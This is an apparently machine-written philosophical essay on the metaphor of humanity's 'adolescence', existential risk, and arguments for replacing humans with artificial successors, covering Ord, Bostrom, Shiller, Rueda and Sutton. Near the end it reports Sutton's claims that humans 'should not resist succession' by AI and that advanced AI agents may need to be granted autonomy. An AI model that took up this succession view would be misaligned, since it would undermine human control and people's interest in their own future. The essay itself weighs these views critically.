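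MacAskill also measures humanity's age in lives instead of calendar years. He asks the reader to imagine living every human life in turn, from the first *Homo sapiens* onwards. In an essay on this thought experiment, he estimates that about 10% of this combined life so far was spent hunting and gathering and 60% farming. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the total so far at 3.7 trillion years. If the world population now fell to a tenth of its present size, about 775 million, and humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, people would live 775 trillion years in a million calendar years. The 3.7 trillion years behind us are about 0.5% of that, equivalent to a little under five months of an 80-year life.

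These comparisons make humanity 16 years old, 24 years old, five months old or born last week. None of these figures is a mistake, but they vary so widely that it would be unwise to base much of an argument on the word "adolescent". Nearly all of them, though, put most of humanity's life in the future.

Even that is true only if humanity survives. A 16-year-old is 16 however long he lives, but a species' age on this scale depends on when it ends. If humanity destroyed itself a century from now, it would already be nearly 80 today, with about two weeks to live. In an interview with Ord, Fitch calls the species "barely adolescent (one hopes)", which allows for this possibility.

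Species probably don't wear out with age as people do, though the scale also implies that they do. A man of 70 has fewer years ahead of him than a man of 20, mainly because his body is wearing out. But if a mammal species has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, whatever its age, it can expect another million years on average at any point in its history, with about a 37% chance of lasting the next million. On that assumption, a species 700,000 years old has as long left, on average, as a new one, and humanity's youth is no reason to expect a long future.

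### Power without wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan is the usual source for the warning. In the film of his novel *Contact*, a panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilisation, and she says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Ord begins his first chapter with a passage from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) about creatures on many planets who discover science and suddenly gain the power to save or take lives on a huge scale. Some limit what they may do and survive the "time of perils", while others perish. Ord also quotes Sagan's complaint that we have become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

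Ord's example is from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American warships were dropping warning charges around a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. Its captain, thinking war might already have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board this one and refused.

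Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, compared with roughly one in a hundred for extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century. He says these figures can't be precise. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries. A species with a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year has about a one-in-10,000 chance of dying out each century. Ord's estimate is more than a thousand times higher, though it also covers some disasters besides extinction. He concludes that the present period can't last more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or suffer a catastrophe.

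This is the best use of the comparison. A boy with a new driving licence is in more danger at 17 than he was at 10 or will be at 40, because of what he can now do. But the comparison makes our position look safer than it is. Teenagers learn a good deal by making mistakes, and someone older is usually there to help when they get into trouble. Ord points out that humanity has no parents, and that it needs foresight instead of trial and error because existential risks allow no second chances.

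MacAskill stresses how long the consequences of a bad decision can last. A teenager's choices can affect the rest of his life, and MacAskill thinks that choices made this century could affect everyone who ever lives. He later judged some of the risks he took when he was young to be foolish because, although they probably wouldn't have killed him, the chance that they would was still too high. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of the book, Wolfendale describes MacAskill's picture of present society as molten glass, easy to shape now but liable to keep its shape for a very long time once it has set.

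Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, took up Sagan's phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that opens with the scene from *Contact* and applies Sagan's warning to AI. Although the title refers to technology's adolescence, Amodei describes a test of "who we are as a species" and doubts that our institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

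These warnings could all be correct even if nobody ever became posthuman. A teenager who stops driving drunk will probably live to be 40, but that doesn't determine what she will do with her life.

### From a warning to a goal

*The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, quotes Ord's statement that reaching our full potential would likely involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today". Ord adds that preserving humanity for ever as it is now may also "squander our legacy". He writes that he loves humanity "because of our capacity to flourish" and not because we are *Homo sapiens*. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, on the website Edge, he speaks of protecting "this seed of humanity" so that it can grow into "something even more amazing".

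A reader could accept Ord's one-in-six estimate and every figure in the table and still hope that people will keep ordinary bodies and lifespans for the next million years. To get from the danger to a case for transforming humanity, Ord needs the further premise that the best lives are out of reach for beings like us.

Ord argues that life's best moments are glimpses of heights far above the present level, and that our descendants might discover whole new categories of value, "music we lack the ears to hear". The New York Review of Books also quotes his phrase "modes of thought beyond our present understanding". Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* makes a similar case and has a similar weakness. Wonderful moments are good evidence that human life can be wonderful, but much weaker evidence about any other kind of life.

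Ord is fairly cautious: he writes "likely" and "may", and he doesn't say that anyone should make *Homo sapiens* die out. The American Scholar goes further when it groups him with transhumanists who think our species is doomed to disappear, but "by climbing instead of falling". Some people could transform themselves while others stayed as they are, so the species wouldn't have to disappear. The magazine is more convincing when it says the problem is the word "us". Ord promises that trillions of years lie ahead of "us", but if he is right about transformation, the beings who enjoy most of that time won't be much like his readers.

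Other writers are less clear about what growing up would involve. An article on the Israeli website Madan says that humanity must embrace longtermism, the view that the long-run future should be a main concern now, "to mature as a species". This would mean changing people's priorities rather than their bodies. Amodei does mention changes to bodies and minds. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes him as writing that rapid medical progress might let people "radically modify human biology", and that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres takes such transcendence to be the ultimate goal. But Amodei presents these changes as possibilities and adds that uploading carries risks, so the quoted passages alone don't show that he thinks humanity *should* change in these ways.

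### Catastrophe as lost potential

The idea of potential links Ord's warning to his hopes for transformation, because he considers a catastrophe existential if it destroys humanity's potential. Besides extinction, he counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. This is a sensible way to classify disasters because it explains why a permanent global tyranny belongs on the same list as an asteroid impact, even though the tyranny might keep its subjects alive.

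Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* adds permanent stagnation to the list. Humanity stagnates in this sense if it survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Bostrom also suggests in the paper that a permanent bar on changing human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

That suggestion sounds strange on its own. It follows fairly naturally, however, if we add two assumptions to the definition:

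1. An existential catastrophe destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.
2. Humanity's potential is the value that humans and their successors could bring about.
3. Most of that value requires capacities that present humans don't have.
4. So if humans survive for ever but can never change, most of the potential is lost.
5. And if *Homo sapiens* dies out but its successors bring about that value, little of the potential is lost.

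The result can be lopsided. Suppose, for illustration, that the best posthuman future is worth 100 and a billion years of good, unmodified human life is worth 1.

| Outcome | Value | Share of potential lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and leave no successors | 0 | 100% |
| Humans live well for a billion years and never change | 1 | 99% |
| Posthumans flourish and humans die out | 100 | 0% |
| Posthumans flourish, and humans live on in a small part of the universe | just under 100 | almost 0% |

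By this measure, a billion good years for humanity is barely better than imminent extinction. The last two rows also score nearly the same, though the difference between them is enormous for anyone who wants human beings to exist in the year 3000. If the humans in the last row use resources that posthumans could use better, replacement scores slightly higher. Ord and Bostrom don't draw this conclusion in the passages above, and the numbers could easily be less extreme. But someone who defines catastrophe as lost potential, without specifying who should realise it, has no objection to replacement as such.

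Losing most of one's potential is also probably not always a catastrophe. A girl who could have been a great pianist might become a contented vet instead. She would have realised only part of her potential, but her life would not have been a disaster. Similarly, a future of a billion good years could be very good even if it fell far short of the best possible one.

Bostrom can fairly answer that he objects to closing the option permanently. If the girl's parents had damaged her hands so that she could never play, they would have wronged her even if she later loved being a vet. A permanent ban on changing human nature might likewise wrong people who would have chosen to change, perhaps thousands of years from now. This seems a good reason to keep the option open, but not a reason for everyone to take it, just as the girl's right to undamaged hands doesn't oblige her to practise.

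### What an adult species would be

A 16-year-old has an adult form to grow into, which we know roughly because billions of people have reached it, but a species has no such form. Her bones will stop growing, and her judgement may improve. Natural selection adapts a population to its circumstances, and when these change the population may change again, so it is never finished. Horseshoe crabs look much as they did hundreds of millions of years ago, and nobody thinks they are stunted. Nor does it make sense to say that *Homo erectus* grew up, or failed to, in its almost two million years. Ord's "seed of humanity" has the same problem, since an acorn can grow only into an oak, and he plainly doesn't think our future is fixed like that.

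*Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres* reports Torres's complaint that longtermism relies on a flawed analogy "between individual persons and humanity as a whole". The complaint is fair against the idea that transformation is humanity's adulthood, but it is too sweeping if it also covers the warning about humanity's adolescence, since that warning requires only that humanity has a lot of power and not much caution.

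Taken literally, the comparison even counts against transformation, because a girl who grows up remains a human being. Ord's arithmetic is also a problem. His million years is how long a mammalian species lasts before it disappears, so if everyone became posthuman next century and *Homo sapiens* vanished, humanity would have died at 16 on that scale. To call the same event coming of age, Ord has to use "humanity" to mean whatever lineage or civilisation comes out of the species, rather than the species itself. He may be entitled to use the word that way, but then he can't use the lifespan of mammalian species to work out how old humanity is.

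Anyone who calls a species mature needs a standard from outside biology, and writers in this debate use different ones. In his introduction, Ord complains that humanity lacks "maturity, coordination and foresight", and he wants a society that will never again put its whole future at risk. People could build that society with the bodies they have. Bostrom's standard, technological maturity, is nearly the opposite, since it concerns how much a civilisation can do rather than how well it chooses. Even a reckless civilisation could reach it, at least briefly, and this was the sort of power that worried Sagan. Bostrom knows that a technologically mature civilisation could still go badly wrong, but the word "maturity" makes his standard sound like a measure of good judgement.

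Any of these standards may be worth defending, but whoever defends one has to argue that foresight, power or flourishing is good, because the fact that teenagers become adults doesn't show this. Bostrom's comparison for individuals had better support, because he could point to actual adults and say that growing up was good for them.

A teenager is also a single person, so it is easy to see why she should be careful. If she gives up her evenings to study medicine, she is the one who later becomes a doctor. MacAskill's thought experiment gives humanity this kind of unity by asking the reader to imagine living every life herself. Wolfendale objects that it presents what we owe to other people as if we owed it to ourselves. People who give something up today for those living in the year 500,000 will get nothing back. They may still be right to do it, but they would be acting from generosity or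 justice, not prudence.

Humanity also cannot make up its mind the way a teenager can. A teenager who decides to become a vet decides only for herself, but a government or company that decides what "humanity" will grow into decides for billions of people, many of whom would have chosen differently. Wolfendale accepts that ethics may require people to cooperate, but denies that it should compel them "to act as one".

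### Potential as a set of options

Defenders of longtermism reply that humanity's potential doesn't have to mean a particular adult form. Belfield, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepts that Bostrom thinks a posthuman, space-faring future is desirable, but says that longtermism isn't committed to it. He thinks Ord made an important change by defining existential risk in terms of humanity's potential and proposing a "Long Reflection", in which people would hold off on transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement while they work out what to do with that potential. If they then decided never to become posthuman or leave Earth, longtermists need not regard this as destroying humanity's potential, since it would be "simply one choice" about how to use it.

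On this reading, humanity resembles a teenager who finishes school before choosing a career, and no particular career counts as growing up. This is an improvement because it removes the need for a species-typical adult. It would also let someone take existential risk seriously while hoping that humans stay much as they are.

Belfield's view is harder to reconcile with Ord's remark that we might squander our legacy by staying as we are. The two fit best if the problem is making that choice permanent. If people decided each century to remain human, their grandchildren could still decide otherwise, but a generation that made the decision irreversible would destroy many options, however carefully it had reflected first. If the Long Reflection ended in a permanent ban on becoming posthuman, Belfield would call it a choice, while Ord might fear that it had wasted most of our potential.

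Replacement also destroys options, and defenders of this reply don't always consider what follows from that. Once the last humans have gone, nobody can choose an ordinary human life or have human children unless the successors bring humans back. So if losing options makes something an existential catastrophe, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* counts as a loss even if splendid successors survive it. Defenders of replacement could say that this option is worth little compared with the ones that replacement makes possible. But then they are ranking futures by how good they think they are, and "potential" again means reaching the best ones.

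Wolfendale doubts that a period of reflection ending in a final decision is a good model of maturity. MacAskill describes this reflection as a stable period in which people are "safe from calamity" and can debate what the most flourishing society would be. Wolfendale compares it to a gap year before joining the family business, in this case having as many happy descendants as possible. The comparison is a little unfair to MacAskill, who says he is uncertain about values and recommends keeping options open, but Wolfendale is right that a period of debate can still end with one generation fixing the values of all the others.

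Wolfendale prefers Immanuel Kant's account of growing up. Kant called enlightenment our emergence from "self-imposed immaturity", by which he meant that people should think for themselves instead of relying on fixed rules. On Wolfendale's reading, this process never ends in a settled answer, because each generation has the authority to break with the last one's views about how to live. He would welcome many kinds of posthuman life, alongside "flesh and blood humans sailing the stars", and he thinks that voluntary extinction would be "a tragedy, but not a crime". He rejects a single plan for what our descendants must become. The same objection would apply to a plan to keep them all human for ever.

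## Shiller's argument for replacing humans with better-off artificial beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller views voluntary extinction more favorably than Wolfendale does. In his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", he argues that once people can build artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, "the good and decent thing" would be to replace ourselves with them. He compares humanity to a couple choosing which child to have, and rests his case on how good the successors' lives would be.

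### The argument

Shiller's argument runs as follows:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build them without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so their lives could be much better than ours.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings would then come to exist.
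4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if they supported artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
6. So we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give the resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. Everyone alive could reach old age, and the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Replacement of this kind would be terminal extinction without final extinction. Shiller doesn't want to bar anyone from having human children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to carry on. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all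 animal life, since wild animals lead desperate lives and use resources.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. On consciousness, he says only that neurons seem to control everything we do and engineers keep getting better at copying them, so a machine with the right structure would probably act as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to believe that it felt as we do. On human failings, he notes that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not these made them happy. This explains why there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show that improvement would be easy. He also says that psychology is far from curing our emotional problems. If we know so little about what makes a mind stable and kind, it isn't obvious that we could build one from scratch.

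Shiller spends most of his effort on the third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the widely accepted principle that we shouldn't make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more. Suppose we go on burning coal because it is cheap, and people 200 years from now have harder lives as a result. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so without it those particular people would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Shiller infers that burning the coal is wrong because we could have chosen a higher overall level of well-being, whoever would have enjoyed it. If so, a higher level should likewise count in favour of a policy.

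He adds that almost every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. Most people think that keeping a tenth of your income when you could have given it away is less wrong than stealing the same amount.

### Choosing among possible children

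Shiller models the choice on procreative beneficence, a principle the bioethicist Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It says that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, given the available evidence. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as choosing between embryos. A couple who pick the healthier of two embryos haven't injured a child, because one possible child comes into existence and the other doesn't. Shiller imagines humanity making the same kind of choice on a larger scale, so his proposal requires no killing. He thinks it makes no moral difference that the better-off children would be silicon.

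Suppose Anna and Ben's neighbours have a spare embryo with better prospects than any child Anna and Ben could conceive. If it really is irrelevant who the child comes from, the principle would require Anna and Ben to bring up the neighbours' child instead of their own. We can avoid this demanding result by taking "the children they could have" to mean children who would be theirs, as most readers probably do. But then people can reasonably apply the same restriction to humanity's descendants, and Shiller would need something like Hanson's claim that AIs are literally our descendants.

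Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, notes that Savulescu's principle applies only to people who are going to have children anyway. He thinks humanity meets this condition because nearly everyone wants humanity to continue. But most of them want *human* children, so it is a little unfair to use that wish to argue for having no human children. Savulescu himself suggests, in a 2009 chapter that Rueda quotes, that there could be a case for creating "such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

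### A comparison with numbers

Suppose our resources can support ten beings, either humans with a welfare of 5 each or artificial beings with a welfare of 8 each. The totals are 50 and 80, so replacement is better by 30. But the artificial beings might not be conscious, in which case their total would be 0. If *p* is the chance that they are conscious, their expected total is 80 × *p*, which is above 50 only if *p* is above 62.5%. If the last humans also lose 10 units of welfare in total, perhaps because they wanted grandchildren, replacement is better only if 80 × *p* − 10 is above 50, so *p* must be above 75%.

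The threshold depends on the other assumptions:

| Situation | Human total | Successors' total if conscious | Loss to the last humans | Chance of consciousness must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten humans at 5 or ten successors at 8 | 50 | 80 | 0 | 62.5% |
| The last humans lose something | 50 | 80 | 10 | 75% |
| The same, but the benefits last for 100 generations | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 62.6% |
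| Humans improve their own lives to 7 each | 70 | 80 | 10 | 100%, so replacement can't win |
| Successors need half the resources, so there are twenty | 50 | 160 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Twenty successors at only 4 each | 50 | 80 | 10 | 75% |

Shiller says that the advantages of a perpetual utopia would keep accruing, so over many generations the loss to the last humans would hardly matter. Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious doesn't become less important over time, because if they feel nothing, every later generation is worth nothing too.

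The last row shows a danger in relying on totals. Each successor there has a worse life than a human, yet replacement does as well as with ten successors at 8. Shiller avoids this result by requiring the successors' lives to be significantly better than ours, but someone who favours replacement because the total is higher has no obvious reason to add that requirement.

Premise 1 is the weakest point. Shiller says it is "very reasonable" to think we can never know whether we have created a mind. He warns sceptics not to rely on this, since we may come to understand minds better, but that seems to be a reason to wait until we do. At a 70% chance of consciousness, replacement has an expected total of 56, compared with 50 for keeping humans, but there is also a 30% chance that nobody on the planet feels anything and no humans are left to notice the mistake. If there is instead a 70% chance that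 the successors flourish at a welfare level of 8, a 20% chance that they feel nothing and a 10% chance that they suffer at −8, the expected total falls to 48, and keeping humans is better.

Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead, as Bostrom hopes. He replies that it would be easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. This may well be true of bodies like ours, but people who could survive uploading would need no farmland and wouldn't have to be replaced.

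Shiller also answers the objection that human failings give our lives depth. He replies that designers could include any failings that do, even a gambling problem or bad luck in love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. This is convincing, since nobody teaches a child to be bad with money so that she will enjoy being solvent later.

On these numbers, the case for replacing every human is much weaker than the case for creating many artificial beings. Nine successors and one human have a total welfare of 77, only 3 less than ten successors. Shiller allows that we might keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities for the sake of diversity, in which case his argument would no longer require human extinction.

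### Rueda on a duty of self-extinction

Rueda considers successors who descend from us biologically. Parents could pass genetic enhancements on to their children, and the changes could build up over a very long time until enhanced and unenhanced people were two species, unable to have children together. From the ordinary duty to benefit others, Rueda derives what he calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a moral duty to direct the enhancement of humans and transhumans towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors".

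Rueda argues that humanity could have a duty to die out, at least for a strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being regardless of which species enjoys it. If each posthuman had twice the welfare of a human, six posthumans would have more total welfare than ten humans. Rueda also draws on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that possible people with happy lives ahead of them have an interest in existing. On this view, human extinction could be a duty and not just an act of exceptional generosity. Rueda admits that the duty would be strange, because humanity as a whole would owe it and would disappear by fulfilling it.

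Rueda moves too quickly from the claim that posthumans would have better lives to the conclusion that humans should go extinct. If there is room for both, a utilitarian should want both, as long as human lives are worth living. The conclusion follows only if humans use resources that posthumans could use better, which is Shiller's fourth premise.

In the end, Rueda rejects the principle, for three reasons:

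- Many people would refuse to take part, so the two species would probably live side by side. One might dominate the other, and unequal access to enhancement could divide societies long before that.
- Present and intermediate generations would pay for benefits that might never arrive. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end everything halfway, and the money could have gone to fighting poverty or climate change.
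- Posthumans might not value what we had chosen for them. (Rueda calls this the alignment problem, though he isn't talking about AI.)

A utilitarian could accept the first two and still believe in the principle, since they are harms and risks to weigh against a possibly enormous benefit. The third is more serious because it casts doubt on the benefit itself. Rueda adds that posthumans might be dissatisfied with their own level of well-being and want to make way for post-posthumans, and so on without end. Beings at 8 would give way to beings at 12, and those to beings at 20. Shiller could reply that he wants successors whose lives are already close to the best possible, so the series would soon stop. But he would have to know what the best possible life was for a kind of being that doesn't exist yet.

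### People who might never exist

If you refuse to give a stranger a kidney, the stranger is worse off, but if nobody builds a certain artificial being, no one is left worse off. Many people conclude that we have reasons to benefit those who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, but no reason to create someone just because she would be happy. On this view, the successors' 80 isn't a benefit to anyone, and replacement is a bad idea because only the last humans' loss of 10 counts.

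Future humans don't exist yet either, so the objection doesn't favour a human future over an artificial one. If we accept it, the choice depends on what people now alive prefer, and it is hard to explain why burning the coal is wrong. Shiller calls the view that we owe little to future generations extreme and says few people hold it.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends a more moderate view, on which a being's misery is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is not a reason to create it. The forum post *against conditional beneficence* replies that Frick simply assumes this asymmetry. The author argues that if someone's suffering can count against a possible world, her flourishing should be able to count in favour of it. Frick's defenders could say that a miserable being would have a complaint against whoever created it, whereas if nobody creates a happy being, no one exists to complain.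 This reply is reasonable, but it won't satisfy people who think happiness makes the world better.

Even if Frick is right, his asymmetry doesn't refute Shiller's argument. A couple may have no duty to have a child, but if they do have one, they still have a good reason to choose the embryo without a painful disease. Similarly, someone who sees no reason to create happy people could agree that if there is going to be a next generation, it should be the happier of the two possible ones. To reject replacement, she would need a reason to prefer human successors even though artificial ones would be better off.

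### Why humanity's survival might matter

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The important difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them, though it isn't clear why that matters so much.

Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, looks for the answer in the lives of people who exist now. In his doomsday scenario, you live out your normal lifespan, but everyone else dies soon after you do. Much of what you are doing might then come to seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in a specific sense, because the prospect that humanity will soon disappear would do more to stop us from valuing other things than the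 prospect of our own deaths.

If Scheffler is right, Shiller's fifth premise is harder to defend, because the last humans could lose a great deal without dying early. If each of the ten lost 3, that would cancel the successors' whole advantage for one generation, even if the successors were certain to be conscious. Shiller could still answer that this advantage would last for many generations. A slow decline would also help his argument, since nobody would have to face humanity's imminent disappearance for several centuries.

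The successors themselves might also prevent some of this loss. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife" in which human-like lives continue after our own. How much this would help depends on what a person cares about. A mathematician might be happy for machines to finish her proof, but a doctor looking for a cure for childhood leukaemia would have much less reason to continue if there would soon be no more children.

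Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening its end, so our descendants may face a conflict between these two kinds of reasons. If he is right, Shiller gives too little weight to these attachments, which provide most of the case for continuing.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a reason to ensure humanity's survival that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. The reason is that humanity has final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the fitting response. Frick contrasts this with the view that we should ensure humanity's survival in order to maximise the number of happy lives. A museum with limited wall space doesn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. If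 we should value humanity in a similar way, a higher total of welfare isn't enough to justify letting it end.

But it matters what we value humanity for. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reports that Frick mentions our capacities for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art and music, and our sense of history. Shiller's artificial beings could have all of these. To prefer humanity to them, we would have to value humanity itself and not only these traits, as people value a particular painting and not only its beauty.

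Finneron-Burns answers Shiller by including human bodies in her definition of humanity, along with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She also holds that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. This is too strong, because someone can grieve for humanity in either case and still prefer a planet of happy artificial beings to an empty one.

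Shiller thinks that if preserving a species has value, a token number of its members is enough. One of Finneron-Burns's examples suggests that a token number can be too small. She imagines a man and a woman who survive a catastrophe and can support themselves but never rebuild the population, and she suspects that most of us would wonder what the point was. A contented community of two million would be different. So Frick's view may rule out letting humanity disappear, but it wouldn't necessarily rule out letting it shrink to a small fraction of its present size while artificial beings used most of the planet.

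### Loyalty to the species

Shiller suspects that preferring our own species is a bias, like preferring our own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams defends the preference in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. People can favour humans because humans matter more *to us*, without believing that they matter more to the universe. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

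Williams thinks critics of this attitude have no firmer basis for their own view. They usually base moral concern on properties such as rationality and self-awareness, and he asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we care about them, we also care about being human. If critics say they are simply better, they have brought back the cosmic point of view. He also distinguishes favouring humans from racism. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely stopped at "he's black" and instead made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support.

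According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history. Racists could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses, and people who favour humans could offer bad excuses, for example that only humans have souls. He adds that his side needs no cosmic order, because it can appeal to things that people already value and to the badness of suffering. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, and that Williams himself admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference. Grau reads Williams fairly but concedes most of what Savulescu wants. A racist who offered no excuses would still be wrong, so needing no excuses is a poor defence of favouring humans.

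Another of Williams's cases, as Grau describes it, is closer to replacement. Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thinks people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a group might defend its culture against a stronger one, and he suspects that his critics would have to collaborate with the aliens. In Shiller's proposal, we would create our replacements ourselves and then make way for them voluntarily.

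This makes loyalty easier to defend, because nobody needs our place until someone builds the successors. If a Welsh-speaking village keeps having children and teaching them Welsh, it wrongs no one by failing to make room for hypothetical newcomers who would have been happier there. That would change if the newcomers already existed and had nowhere else to live. Likewise, loyalty to humans would be a poor excuse for refusing resources to conscious machines that needed them to survive.

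Savulescu's comparison with racism still has some force. Few people would sympathise with villagers who wanted all their descendants to be white, though they too would only be choosing whom to create. Presumably this is because their wish insults people who already exist, whereas wanting human grandchildren needn't insult anyone. Williams doesn't claim that loyalty is beyond criticism, and he knows how often lies and violence have accompanied it. His view allows people to keep humanity going because it is theirs, but it gives Shiller, who doesn't seem to feel much of this loyalty, no reason to feel more.

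### How people judge extinction

Psychologists have studied whether people's judgements of extinction depend on how good the lost future would have been. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people put them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

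They randomly assigned the participants to different versions of the question:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

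The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the usual ranking. There were 1,251 participants in the British sample and 855 in the American one. In the American sample, the difference between the sterility question and the basic one was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked 196 Oxford students two of the questions, and the share rose from 37% on the basic one to 77% when the future was wonderful. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the shares were 86% and 95%.

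Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who hear the basic question think mainly of the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future. The higher figures for the reminder fit that conclusion. Figures were higher still when the question described a wonderful future, which suggests that people care about how good the lost future would have been as well as how long it would have lasted. But this version, unlike the reminder, also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been responding to that loss.

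The experiment didn't test whether people who care so much about a happy future would accept happier successors, because no version of it included successors. In the wonderful future it described, human beings lived without war, crime or sadness. Participants who wanted to save that future may have cared about the happiness, the humans who would enjoy it, or both. To find out which, researchers would need to add a version in which humans gradually stop having children while conscious artificial beings live wonderfully and look after human knowledge and culture. Shiller expects most people to dislike that future, and thinks their dislike would show only how attached they are to their own species.

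## AI as the next stage of cosmic evolution: Sutton and Faggella

Shiller's case depends on how good the successors' lives would be, while Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella put more weight on history. They think the universe produced stars, then life, then people, and that artificial intelligence comes next. In their view, people who resist it are mistaking one stage of a long process for its goal. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, in 2025. Faggella runs an AI research company and a podcast about what should come after humanity.

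### Sutton's four ages

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four ages. In the first, there were only particles. In the second, particles gathered into stars, which made the heavier elements that planets need. In the third, replicators, his word for living things that copy themselves, appeared on at least one planet. The fourth is the Age of Design, which he included in the title of a 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*.

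Replicating something, unlike designing it, doesn't require understanding how it works. Two parents can make a child without knowing how a brain works, but they can't choose to improve only the child's memory. An engineer who designs a pump knows what each part does and can change one of them. Humans can design things even though nobody designed us. Sutton expects the age of design to begin in earnest when designed things become designers too. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he thinks creating such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe.

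In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, even if AI killed us all. In a July 2023 talk on "AI succession", which drew a good deal on Moravec, he said that "we should not resist succession". At a Toronto conference the same year, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

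Sutton gave his reasons for thinking succession inevitable in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

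So power will pass to AIs or to humans augmented by AI. In the second case, people will have transformed themselves without necessarily being replaced. The argument could therefore be sound without showing that humans will disappear.

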